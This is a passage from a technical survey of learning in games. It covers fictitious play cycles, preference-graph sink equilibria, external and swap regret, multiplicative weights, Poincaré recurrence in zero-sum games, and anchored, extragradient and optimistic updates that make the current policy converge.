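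If all three start with heads, only the first player wants to switch. That gives the second player a reason to switch, then the third, and then the first player wants to switch back, so play again goes through six steps. Between two switches by the first player, the third player shows the same side for two runs and the opposite side for a third, which lasts until the two counts are equal. Each run is therefore as long as the previous two together, as in the Fibonacci sequence. This rule is even simpler than the one in Shapley's game, and it makes the growth factor the golden ratio, about 1.62. Each player's share of heads swings between 19% and 81%. In every round of the cycle two players win and one loses, so the three players' payoffs total 1, compared with 0 at the equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, report that Kleinberg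 and colleagues independently discovered a family of such games in 2011 and found that payoffs in the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

Cycling can also greatly reduce the players' payoffs, even when they want the same thing. In a coordination game, both players do best by choosing the same action, and each matching pair is an equilibrium. Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, imagine two groups of academics who choose among three doctrines, each with two variants. Both groups earn 24 if they pick the same variant, but only 6 if they pick different variants of one doctrine. Once they disagree, the best reply to each group's tally is the variant that the other chose in the previous round, so both switch at once and disagree again.

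While the groups alternate between the variants of the first doctrine, staying with it would earn an average of 15 per round and moving to the second would earn 18. Both groups eventually move to the second doctrine, still disagreeing, then to the third and back to the first, and they earn 6 per round indefinitely. The periods spent on successive doctrines last 2, 14 and 74 rounds. Each length is six times the previous one minus five times the one before that, so the ratio of successive lengths tends to five.

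Foster and Young acknowledge that a slight change in the payoffs, or a single deviation by one player, would end the squabble in this example. Their second example is less delicate. Two riders choose places on a merry-go-round and would most like to sit together, but if the number of places is odd and at least seven, some starting histories lead them to chase each other round it forever. To escape such cycles, Foster and Young propose that players forget old rounds and respond to a random sample of recent ones. If the sample covers at most half of what the players remember, they eventually coordinate with probability one. Forgetting without random sampling is not enough, because even with two actions each, players who fail to coordinate in the first round can keep failing forever.

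### Where the average does converge

Besides zero-sum games, fictitious play converges in several other classes of game, for different reasons.

- **Two actions each.** A player's best response depends only on whether the first action earns more than the second. Rescaling this difference changes no choices, and the right rescaling turns the game into either a zero-sum game or one in which both players receive the same payoff. Fictitious play converges in both. Monderer and Sela note that certain degenerate games with ties are an exception.
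- **Two actions against any number.** Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, reduces the two averages to a point in the plane. One coordinate is the first player's probability of the first action, and the other is how much more that action earns than the second. The point's path cannot cross itself, so it must either converge or approach a closed loop. An argument from similar triangles turns any such loop into one with two fewer sides, and eventually into a four-sided loop, which cannot exist. The proof covers continuous time and games without tied payoffs.
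- **Potential games.** In a potential game, every player's gain from a change of action equals the change in one shared function, so the players choose as if they were all maximising that function. With two players in continuous time, its value at the averages rises at a rate equal to the players' total possible gain from deviating, divided by *t*. The function has a maximum, so the possible gains must die away.
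- **Dominance-solvable games.** In these games, repeatedly deleting actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does leaves one action per player. Fictitious play never chooses such an action, except perhaps in the first round, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero. The next layer of actions then stops being worth playing, and so on until only one action per player is left.

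These guarantees do not limit how long convergence takes. In 2023 Panageas and colleagues proved that fictitious play can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to reach an equilibrium, even in two-player games with identical payoffs.

A staircase of payoffs illustrates how this can happen. Suppose two players with ten actions each both receive the same amount. The pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and so on up to (10, 10) pay 1, 1 + 1/18, 1 + 2/18 and so on up to 2, and all other pairs pay 0. Play starts on the lowest step, (1, 1). At (1, 2), the first player's second action would earn only 1/18 more per round than the first, and it would have earned nothing against the second player's old action. Each new action has to make up a deficit like this at about 1/18 per round, so from the second step on, each step takes at least 18 times as many rounds as all the play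 before it. Reaching (10, 10) takes more than 18¹⁷ rounds, or about 2 × 10²¹, although the players could have earned 2 per round by playing it from the start.

### Why longer cycles do not close in on an equilibrium

The games that converge are the special cases, not Shapley's game. Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, consider any repeating sequence of play in continuous time. At each switch, the player who switches is indifferent between the old action and the new one, which gives one linear equation for each run of play between switches. These equations give the run lengths in the next cycle as a fixed matrix times those in the current cycle.

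The long-run behaviour depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which particular combinations of run lengths grow or shrink on each lap. Krishna and Sjöström prove that for almost all payoffs the nonzero eigenvalues multiply to 1. If both players use at least three actions in the cycle, these eigenvalues almost never all have size 1, so at least one is larger than 1 and the runs grow exponentially. In Shapley's game the largest is *r*⁶, about 9.9, and two others have a size of about 0.32, which keeps the product at 1. Fictitious play therefore almost never converges in a cycle to an equilibrium in which both players mix three or more actions. Zero-sum games are exceptions because their payoffs satisfy exact equations that a small change would break.

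In continuous time, the average does converge when the cycle has four action pairs, as in two-player matching pennies. Biggar and Papadimitriou calculate that each run's length is the previous run's length multiplied by a ratio of two payoff differences, and that these ratios cancel over a full lap. Every lap therefore takes the same time, and each new lap is a smaller share of the total time.

The theorem also assumes that only one player switches at a time, but when a single learner plays against itself with one tally, both sides switch together. Krishna and Sjöström's example is rock-paper-scissors in which a loss scores −1 and a win scores *α*. While the learner plays rock, paper's tally rises by *α* per round and scissors' falls by 1. If paper starts *d* behind rock, the run of rock lasts *d*/*α* rounds and leaves scissors *d*/*α* behind. Each run is therefore 1/*α* times as long as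 the last. The average converges if *α* is at least 1. If *α* is 1/2, each run is twice as long as the one before and the average cycles forever.

A loss earns 0 in Shapley's game, so a single learner's average converges there as well. If the learner keeps its current action when two actions have equal scores, it soon plays each action for three rounds at a time, and its average approaches one third on every action. But the two copies always choose the same action, so they tie in every round and earn 0, less than they would at the equilibrium or on the six-step cycle.

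### Reading cycles off the preference graph

No learning rule in which players adjust without using each other's payoffs reaches equilibrium in every game. Some game theorists therefore no longer treat cycles as failures and instead ask which ones learning will follow. Their main tool is the preference graph, whose nodes are action profiles, each listing one action per player. An arrow runs from one profile to another if only one player's action differs and that player earns at least as much in the second.

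A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can reach every other by following arrows. In Shapley's game, if the winner earns 3, the loser earns 2 and both earn 0 for a tie, the cycle of six untied profiles is a sink equilibrium, because either player gains by leaving a tie and neither gains by moving into one. The six-step cycle in Jordan's game is another.

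Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for whether a proposed cycle is stable, in the sense that play from a whole region of starting points follows it and ends up in the same long-run pattern. While the players stay at one profile, every action's score changes at a constant rate. The time until the next switch is a linear function of the scores, so a matrix takes the scores at one switch to the scores at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in the cycle gives one matrix for the full lap. The cycle is stable if that matrix meets two conditions:

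- One real eigenvalue is larger in size than all the others. It is then necessarily greater than 1, and it is the factor by which the runs lengthen on each lap.
- The scores in the matching eigenvector produce the cycle, with each profile in turn the best response for a positive length of time.

The test takes polynomial time for a given cycle. The complexity of finding a stable cycle, or of determining whether a game has one, is an open problem.

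Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that exactly the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, so the cycles do not result from fictitious play's all-or-nothing choices. The replicator dynamic is a smooth rule that raises the probability of each action in proportion to how much more it earns than the current policy. As the accumulated scores grow, this rule puts nearly all its probability on the leading action, and its path approaches that of fictitious play.

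Any cycle that is a sink equilibrium attracts the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. If the cycle has more than four profiles, it is also stable under fictitious play in continuous time. The easier part of the proof is that players switch only along arrows in the graph and no arrow leaves the cycle, so play that starts there stays there. The harder part is showing that the runs keep growing. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game needed particular payoffs or long calculations, whereas this theorem covers every game with the same arrows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Foster and Young's merry-go-round, either rider could gain by joining the other, so arrows do leave the cycle, yet fictitious play can follow it forever.

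The graph is less informative about sets of profiles that are not simple cycles. Abbadi and colleagues study a broad family of smooth learning rules, including the replicator dynamic, and prove that if a region of policies is stable, no strictly profitable change of action leads out of the profiles it contains. The converse holds when the profiles come from restricting each player to a subset of actions, but not in general.

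Their counterexample has three players with two actions each, so its eight profiles are the corners of a cube. Seven of them form a set that no arrow leaves. The corresponding region of policies consists of the three faces of the cube that avoid the eighth corner. Near the centre of the top face, two players mix their actions, and the third gains on average by moving down. Moving down would lower the third player's payoff at the corner directly above the excluded one, but the third player has to respond to the whole mixture. The excluded corner therefore gets some probability, and play drifts away from the region. In another of their examples, four games have identical graphs and differ in a single payoff, yet learning in them approaches different faces of the cube.

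Abbadi and colleagues recover a prediction by taking the sizes of the payoffs into account again. For a profile inside the set and one outside it, they add up what each player would gain by switching alone to their action in the outside profile. If the total is negative for every such pair, the region attracts all nearby play. For the replicator dynamic, the total can also be zero, as long as no arrow leaves the set. The cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games satisfy this weaker condition. Some stable sets satisfy neither condition, so there is still no complete description of what learning settles into.

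### The cycle's average as a prediction

Even if play cycles, an observer may be able to predict how often each action occurs. In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) propose the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) as a prediction. The Shapley polygon is the closed path that the averages approach under fictitious play, and the TASP is the average position over one lap in continuous time, with the path followed at a steady pace.

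Under ordinary fictitious play, each lap takes longer than the last and the average of play never converges, so the TASP gives no direct prediction. Benaïm and colleagues let the learner discount the past, so that each round counts for *δ* times as much as the round after it, with *δ* slightly below 1. The discounted average, which the learner responds to, still goes round the polygon, but at constant speed. The undiscounted average of all play then converges to a limit that approaches the TASP as *δ* approaches 1.

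One of their examples is a rock-paper-scissors game for a single population of identical learners, in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2 or −3. The equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, and the TASP is 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37. These are close enough that an experimenter who looked only at average play could easily conclude that the players had reached equilibrium.

Benaïm and colleagues believe this happened in laboratory studies of pricing. In two sets of experiments, reported in 2003 and 2006, the overall distribution of prices came very close to the equilibrium, even though learning theory predicts that it is unstable. When Cason, Friedman and Wagener re-examined the 2003 data, they found clear cycles. The TASP explains both observations, but in these games it lies so close to the equilibrium that the averages are weak evidence for it. The cycles are better evidence, but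 only against equilibrium play, since they don't single out the TASP.

A sharper test needs a game in which the two predictions differ widely. Benaïm and colleagues construct one by adding a fourth action that is never the best response to any single action. With their payoffs, the fourth action has a probability of 85% in equilibrium and zero in the TASP. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins ran an experiment of this kind in 2010. As the theory predicts, people used the fourth action less when the equilibrium was unstable and the stakes were high, but its frequency remained far above zero.

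The convergence result also applies only to games with a single cycle of best responses and an equilibrium payoff lower than the payoff from a tie. Other games with more than three actions can have several Shapley polygons or chaotic play. The result also holds only in the limit of very slow forgetting and very little noise, while estimates from experiments suggest that people forget faster and choose with more noise than that. Benaïm and colleagues reply that equilibrium predictions rely on similar limits.

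The prediction also depends on the learning rule. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a rule under which players switch actions with probabilities that depend on their regret. Under this rule, average play in the same unstable rock-paper-scissors games is predicted to converge to the equilibrium.

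## What no-regret learning guarantees and what it leaves cycling

On Shapley's cycle, the players' average regret goes to zero, but even their average policies never settle. Many learning algorithms keep regret low against every opponent, which is enough to bring the average policies to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, although the current policies can still cycle.

### External and swap regret

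Suppose a learner plays *T* rounds. In round *t* it chooses each action *a* with probability *x*ₜ(*a*), then sees *u*ₜ(*a*), the payoff that each action would have earned. The standard measure, external regret, compares the learner's total with that of the best single action *b*:

external regret = max over *b* of Σₜ *u*ₜ(*b*) − Σₜ Σₐ *x*ₜ(*a*) *u*ₜ(*a*)

A learner is no-regret if its external regret, divided by *T*, has a limit of at most zero for every sequence of payoffs, including payoffs from an opponent who adapts.

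Swap regret uses a stricter comparison. A rule *f* names a replacement for each action, and the learner asks how much it would have gained by making that replacement every time it played the action:

swap regret = max over *f* of Σₜ Σₐ *x*ₜ(*a*) [*u*ₜ(*f*(*a*)) − *u*ₜ(*a*)]

*Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which external regret is zero but swap regret is positive. Action 3 earns a reward of 1 in the first round, action 2 in the second and action 1 in the third, and the pattern repeats. A learner that repeatedly plays 3, 1, 2 earns the reward in a third of the rounds. Any single action would have done equally well, so the learner's external regret is zero. But if it had swapped actions 1 and 2 throughout, it would have earned the reward in every round, so its swap regret is two thirds per round.

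### Why fictitious play needs a penalty

In fictitious play, each player picks the action that would have earned the highest total payoff so far. For a single learner, this rule is called follow-the-leader. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that an adversary can keep such a learner from earning anything. With two actions, the adversary gives a payoff of 1 to the action the learner is about to avoid and 0 to the other. One of the two actions would have earned at least half a point per round on average. Every deterministic rule has this weakness because the adversary can predict its choices.

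Fictitious play can leave players with lasting regret even when they want to coordinate, because they can keep missing each other, like the academics in Foster and Young's example. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a two-action case with payoffs of 1 and √2 in which this leaves each player with a regret of at least 0.59 per round. In continuous time, a player's average regret shrinks like 1/*t* whatever the opponent does. Regret can persist in discrete time because players overshoot, which also slows fictitious play in zero-sum games.

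Hartline explains the fix for follow-the-leader using an impossible learner that sees each round's payoffs before choosing, then plays the action with the highest total, including that round. This learner has no regret because its payoff each round is at least as large as the increase in the highest total. Follow-the-leader makes the same choices one round late, so all its regret comes from abrupt changes in the leading action. A learner whose policy changes only slightly from round to round loses little from this delay.

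Follow-the-regularised-leader achieves this with a penalty. Let *U*ₜ(*a*) be the total that action *a* would have earned in the first *t* rounds. The next policy is the *x* that maximises

Σₐ *x*(*a*) *U*ₜ(*a*) − *h*(*x*)/*η*

where the penalty *h* is a convex function, usually smallest when all actions are equally likely, and *η* is the learning rate. A very large *η* makes the penalty negligible and gives back fictitious play. If *h* is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the learner drops actions that fall far enough behind. If *h*(*x*) = Σₐ *x*(*a*) ln *x*(*a*), the solution is multiplicative weights:

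*x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) = exp(*ηU*ₜ(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(*ηU*ₜ(*b*))

Each round multiplies an action's weight by exp(*ηu*ₜ(*a*)), hence the name. As *η* shrinks towards zero, the rule becomes the replicator dynamic.

For *k* actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, a bound on the regret takes three steps.

1. A learner that could use *x*ₜ₊₁ already in round *t* would earn at least the best action's total minus (ln *k*)/*η*. The penalty is the only thing holding it back, and ln *k* is the difference between the penalty's largest and smallest values.
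2. One round of payoffs multiplies an action's probability by at most e^*η*. The real learner, which uses *x*ₜ, therefore earns at least e^(−*η*) times as much.
3. The regret is then at most *ηT* + (ln *k*)/*η*. Choosing *η* = √(ln *k*/*T*) makes this 2√(*T* ln *k*), or 2√(ln *k*/*T*) per round.

On the alternating payoffs where follow-the-leader earns nothing, multiplicative weights with *η* = 0.1 earns 0.4875 per round, compared with 0.5 for the best action. A learner that does not know *T* in advance can lower *η* over time.

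### Where the averages go

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. The distribution may link the players' choices, as a traffic light does. If every player's average regret vanishes, as no-regret learning guarantees, then the joint distribution produced by their policies, averaged over all rounds, approaches the set of these equilibria almost by definition. A player's payoff under this average distribution is its average payoff during learning. Its payoff from switching to a fixed action *b* is what *b* would have earned on average against the same opponents' play. The most the player could gain by switching is therefore its average regret.

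In a two-player zero-sum game with payoff matrix *A*, one more step of the argument gives Nash equilibrium. Let *p* and *q* be the two players' time-averaged strategies and *v* the first player's average payoff.

- The first player's average regret is the largest entry of *Aq* minus *v*.
- The second player's average regret is *v* minus the smallest entry of *A*ᵀ*p*.

Adding these cancels *v* and leaves the duality gap of the averages. Robinson's theorem is therefore also a statement about regret. Lazarsfeld and colleagues point out that fictitious play is not a no-regret method in general, but that in zero-sum games the sum of the two players' regrets, divided by *T*, goes to zero.

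When a single learner plays its current copy in a symmetric zero-sum game, *v* is zero, and the exploitability of the learner's time average equals its average regret. The bound for multiplicative weights grows with the number of actions only through its logarithm. With 76 actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 within about 2.8 million rounds, compared with 10¹⁶ rounds for fictitious play in Abernethy and colleagues' game of that size, if the constant is 1.

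Outside zero-sum games, players can do much worse by following their average policies independently than they did in the joint record of play. Anagnostides and colleagues use the game of chicken, in which two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and if both go they crash and earn −5 each. Suppose that in half the recorded rounds the first driver goes and the second stops, and in the other half the reverse happens. Each driver earns 1/2 on average, and neither can gain by deviating. Each driver's average policy is to go half the time. If the drivers follow these average policies independently, they crash in a quarter of the rounds and earn −1 each on average.

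If every player's average swap regret vanishes, the record of play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deviating even after learning which action the distribution has assigned to it. Multiplicative weights does not guarantee this, because its swap regret can grow in proportion to *T*. Blum and Mansour's 2007 method runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and treats their recommendations as a table of transition probabilities between actions. The learner plays a distribution that these transitions leave unchanged and credits each algorithm with payoffs in proportion to the probability of its own action. This gives swap regret of order √(*Tk* ln *k*).

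Vanishing swap regret also protects the learner against manipulation. Hartline reports that an opponent who knows the learner is using an ordinary no-regret algorithm can sometimes earn more than it could by committing to one policy and letting the learner best-respond, but it cannot do so against an algorithm with vanishing swap regret.

### No regret from playing only bad actions

The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be very large, and an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk shows how little it may exclude. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) presents this example with the payoffs below. The table lists only the row player's payoffs because the game is symmetric.

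| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C, so B and D are strictly dominated. Suppose both players play B in half the rounds and both play D in the other half. Each earns 2/3 per round. A player who had always chosen A would have earned 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1/2, and the same is true of C. Always choosing B or D would have earned only 1/6. Each player's regret is therefore −1/6 per round, which means they do better than any fixed action would have, even though they play only dominated actions.

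The players gain more from coordinating than the 1/3 they waste. External regret does not reveal the waste because switching to a fixed action would lose the coordination. Swap regret reveals it because replacing B with A and D with C keeps the players coordinated and gains 1/3 in every round.

The example shows a flaw in the guarantee, but ordinary algorithms do not behave this way. Under multiplicative weights, A's score rises by 1/3 more than B's in every round, so if both actions start equally likely, the probability of B after *t* rounds is e^(−*ηt*/3) times that of A. With *η* = 0.1, the ratio is below 1 in 20,000 after 300 rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of no-regret rules eliminates strictly dominated actions, because in two-player games these rules end up tracking continuous-time fictitious play. For the same reason, they can also fail to converge to equilibrium.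 In Shapley's game, the players' average play approaches either the equilibrium or the closed path that fictitious play follows.

### Why the current policy keeps returning

Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied how the policies themselves behave when both players of a zero-sum game use follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time. Average regret shrinks like 1/*t*, faster than in discrete time. But if the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play is recurrent from almost every starting point. Matching pennies, in which the first player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, illustrates each step of the proof.

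**Payoff space.** The proof follows scores instead of probabilities. Only differences between scores affect a player's choices, so in matching pennies each player has one number to track, the score of heads minus the score of tails. Call these numbers *z*₁ and *z*₂, and let *p* and *q* be the players' probabilities of heads. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*₁)), and *q* depends on *z*₂ in the same way. The numbers change at rates

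d*z*₁/d*t* = 4*q* − 2 and d*z*₂/d*t* = 2 − 4*p*

**Preserved volume.** The rate of change of *z*₁ depends only on *z*₂, and that of *z*₂ only on *z*₁, so a small patch of starting points in the (*z*₁, *z*₂) plane may stretch and shear during play, but its area stays the same. Volume is also preserved in larger games, because the payoffs of a player's actions depend on the opponent's policy and not on the player's own.

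The proof also needs the scores to stay bounded, because the patch could keep its volume and still drift to infinity, where the policies could converge. It rules this out with a function *G* of the scores that stays constant throughout play. For multiplicative weights, *G* measures how far the policies are from equilibrium using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In matching pennies, a constant *G* means that *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) is also constant, so neither probability can approach 0 or 1, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ stay bounded.

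The patch's copies at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same area and lie in a bounded region, so two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from the overlap shows that some points of the original patch return to it. This is Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890. It applies to patches of any size, so almost every point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

In matching pennies, the path is a closed loop. The table shows one lap, starting with the first player choosing heads 80% of the time.

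| Part of the lap completed | First player's heads | Second player's heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1/8 | 72% | 28% | 0.89 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3/4 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

The current policies never get closer to equilibrium. But *z*₁ returns to its starting value after a full lap, so 4*q* − 2 must average zero over that lap. The average of *q* is therefore exactly 1/2, and so is the average of *p*. The current policy cycles and the average converges because the scores stay within bounds.

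A single learner playing against its current copy also cycles. Under the replicator dynamic in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the product of the three probabilities stays constant, so the policy circles the equilibrium at its starting distance.

The result holds for any penalty, even if the players use different ones, and extends to networks of zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses every action, the policies first drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then keep moving among the rest. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, the current policy can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that no player randomises.

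### Fixed steps spiral outwards

A computer updates play in discrete steps, which turn the closed loops into spirals. Each step follows the tangent to a curve of constant *G*. Because *G* is a convex function of the scores, the curve bends away from its tangent, so each step lands outside the curve and raises *G*, unless play is already at equilibrium. In matching pennies with *η* = 0.1 and the same start, the peak share of heads rises from 80% to about 86% after one lap of about 70 rounds, and to about 91% after two.

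Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this outward movement occurs in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. It persists even if the players use different step sizes, other penalties, or steps that shrink over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the fixed-step case for multiplicative weights. After enough time, at least one action's probability is close to zero at every step. But if the equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough, at least two probabilities repeatedly fall below any given positive threshold and recover to above some fixed level.

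Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. A fixed step also weakens the result for the average policy, because the bound on average regret levels off at a multiple of *η* instead of going to zero. Random noise in the payoffs has a similar effect on the current policy. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that it breaks the recurrence even in continuous time and pushes play, on average, towards policies that give some actions little or no probability.

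Discrete steps can also make play chaotic. In matching pennies, each step multiplies the area of a small patch of scores by 1 + 16*η*²*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*), so nearby starting points tend to spread apart. Cheung and Piliouras used this kind of expansion to prove that discrete learning in zero-sum games is chaotic. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) shows that limit cycles and chaos can also arise without competition, in congestion games. These are potential games, where small steps would normally lead to equilibrium.

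Learning can fail to converge even in continuous time with a shared objective. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues, 2026) constructs a smooth objective for which this happens. The learner's policy swings back and forth ever more slowly, and the objective never falls. After a short initial phase, there is always some unused direction that would noticeably improve the objective. The learner leaves that direction unused because it responds to accumulated totals, which stay negative because each such direction is harmful during other parts of the swing. The construction relies on an objective more intricate than any in a finite game. In finite potential games, follow the regularized leader with the squared penalty converges to a Nash equilibrium.

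### Only strict equilibria attract

Volume is preserved in payoff space in every finite game, zero-sum or not. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, use this to determine which equilibria can be both stable and attracting for the current policy. Such an equilibrium draws in all nearby play, so a patch of starting points around it would have to shrink. If the equilibrium uses every action, the patch would shrink in payoff space too, which volume preservation rules out. With more work, the argument also excludes equilibria that mix only some of the actions.

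The remaining equilibria are strict, meaning that each player has a unique best response, so they are always pure. Near a strict equilibrium, the gap between the score of the equilibrium action and the scores of the others grows without limit. Volume in payoff space is still preserved, but the corresponding policies all move towards one corner of the policy space. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria attract, so under follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time, an equilibrium attracts if and only if it is strict.

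Boone and Mertikopoulos extend the equivalence to discrete steps and noisy feedback. They also extend it from single equilibria to sets of policies that restrict each player to some of the actions. Abbadi and colleagues studied such sets too. A set of this kind is stable and attracting exactly when leaving it always lowers the payoff of the player who leaves. In that case, multiplicative weights approaches the set exponentially fast if its steps do not shrink, and methods with the squared penalty reach it in finitely many steps. But in rock-paper-scissors the only such set contains every policy, so the theorem does not narrow down where play will go.

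### Is convergence of the average enough?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the common claim that no-regret learning converges to equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras reject it for zero-sum games, where it has the strongest support, because players using the standard algorithms move away from equilibrium. In their view, players who reach equilibrium must be using methods designed to seek it. Boone and Mertikopoulos argue that the guarantee can give learning "the veneer of rational behavior but not the substance". Mertikopoulos and colleagues add that convergent, recurrent and chaotic play can all have equally low regret, so low regret can't be used to tell them apart.

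Hartline defends no regret as a standard in its own right. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even with full knowledge of the game, so it is unreasonable to expect simple learners to find one. Low regret is a weaker form of rationality, but it is achievable, and economists have used it to infer bidders' preferences from their bids without assuming that the bidders had reached equilibrium.

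The disagreement matters less once we know what the result is for. Someone who wants to solve a two-player zero-sum game can use the average policy, and its duality gap measures how good the solution is. To play the average policy, a program can store its past versions and draw one at random for each game. Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not in general produce the same policy. Someone who cares only about total payoff during learning needs low regret, whether or not the policies converge.

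A guarantee about the average policy is not enough for a developer who intends to release the latest version. With fixed step sizes and a randomised equilibrium, later versions tend to be more exploitable than earlier ones, and further training makes this worse. In that case, the developer has to keep the old versions or change the update, for example by adding a prediction of the next payoffs or a pull towards an anchor policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) calls the last checkpoint of zero-sum self-play "the worst object the run produced", which is too strong as a general rule. The current policy converges when the only equilibrium is pure, and when the policies follow a closed loop, the last version is no worse than the first.

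## Making the current policy converge, and where that is impossible

Averaging a policy with its earlier versions takes only a few additions when the policy is a short table of probabilities, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to compute the average for a large neural network. Sampling from stored versions avoids this problem, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that doing so takes enormous storage and computation for a language model. Researchers have so far looked instead for updates that bring the current policy itself to equilibrium. Small changes to the usual updates are enough in two-player zero-sum games, but outside those games several theorems rule out whole classes of learning rules.

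### The game *xy*

One player chooses a number *x*, another chooses a number *y*, and the first pays the second *xy*. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. Up to scale, this is matching pennies, because if the players choose heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, the player who wants the coins to match earns 4(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½) on average.

Suppose both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each in the direction that improves its own payoff:

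*x* ← *x* − 0.1*y*  and  *y* ← *y* + 0.1*x*

The new squared distance from equilibrium is (*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, and the distance doubles every 139 steps. Multiplicative weights spirals outward in the same way in matching pennies.

Now add a pull of strength 0.1 towards an anchor at the equilibrium. With steps of size 0.1, the pull removes 1% of each number per step:

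*x* ← 0.99*x* − 0.1*y*  and  *y* ← 0.99*y* + 0.1*x*

The squared distance is now multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 and the distance by about 0.995, so it halves every 139 steps.

Developers don't know where the equilibrium is before training, so the anchor will usually be at some other point (*a*, *b*). With a pull of strength *α* = 0.1, play settles where the pull toward the anchor balances the payoffs, at the solution of *y* = −0.1(*x* − *a*) and *x* = 0.1(*y* − *b*). In general, the limit's distance from equilibrium is *α*/√(1 + *α*²) times the anchor's distance. For *α* = 0.1 this factor is just under a tenth, so an anchor at (1, 0) gives a limit near (0.01, 0.10).

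### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which dates from 1976, needs no anchor. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial point, and then goes back and takes the real step using that gradient. In the *xy* game the trial point is (*x* − 0.1*y*, *y* + 0.1*x*), so the real step is

*x* ← *x* − 0.1(*y* + 0.1*x*) = 0.99*x* − 0.1*y*
*y* ← *y* + 0.1(*x* − 0.1*y*) = 0.99*y* + 0.1*x*

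This is the same as the update with an anchor at the equilibrium. Looking ahead produces the same pull even when the equilibrium is unknown, but it requires two gradient measurements per step.

Optimistic methods avoid the second measurement by assuming the gradient will change by the same amount in the next step as it did in the last. They replace the current gradient *g*ₜ with 2*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁.

| Update in the *xy* game, step size 0.1 | Factor per step | Effect on the distance from the limit | Limit |
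|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.0050 | (distance from equilibrium) doubles in 139 steps | None |
| Anchor at the equilibrium, strength 0.1 | 0.9950 | Halves in 139 steps | Equilibrium |
| Anchor at (1, 0), strength 0.1 | 0.9950 | Halves in 139 steps | (0.01, 0.10) |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | Halves in 139 steps | Equilibrium |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.9949 | Halves in 137 steps | Equilibrium |

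### How fast the current policy can converge

The *xy* game is unusually easy. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the rates for zero-sum games in general. The next table shows them, with the number of rounds it would take to reach a gap of 0.01 at each rate if all constants were 1.

| Learner | Duality gap of the current policies after *T* rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
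|---|---|---|
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient | *T*^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| The same, with a fading pull towards an anchor | *T*^(−1) | 100 |
| A penalty that weakens over time | *T*^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | No rate that holds for every game | – |
| Running average of optimistic multiplicative weights, with *d* actions | (ln *d*)/*T* | 230 for ten actions |

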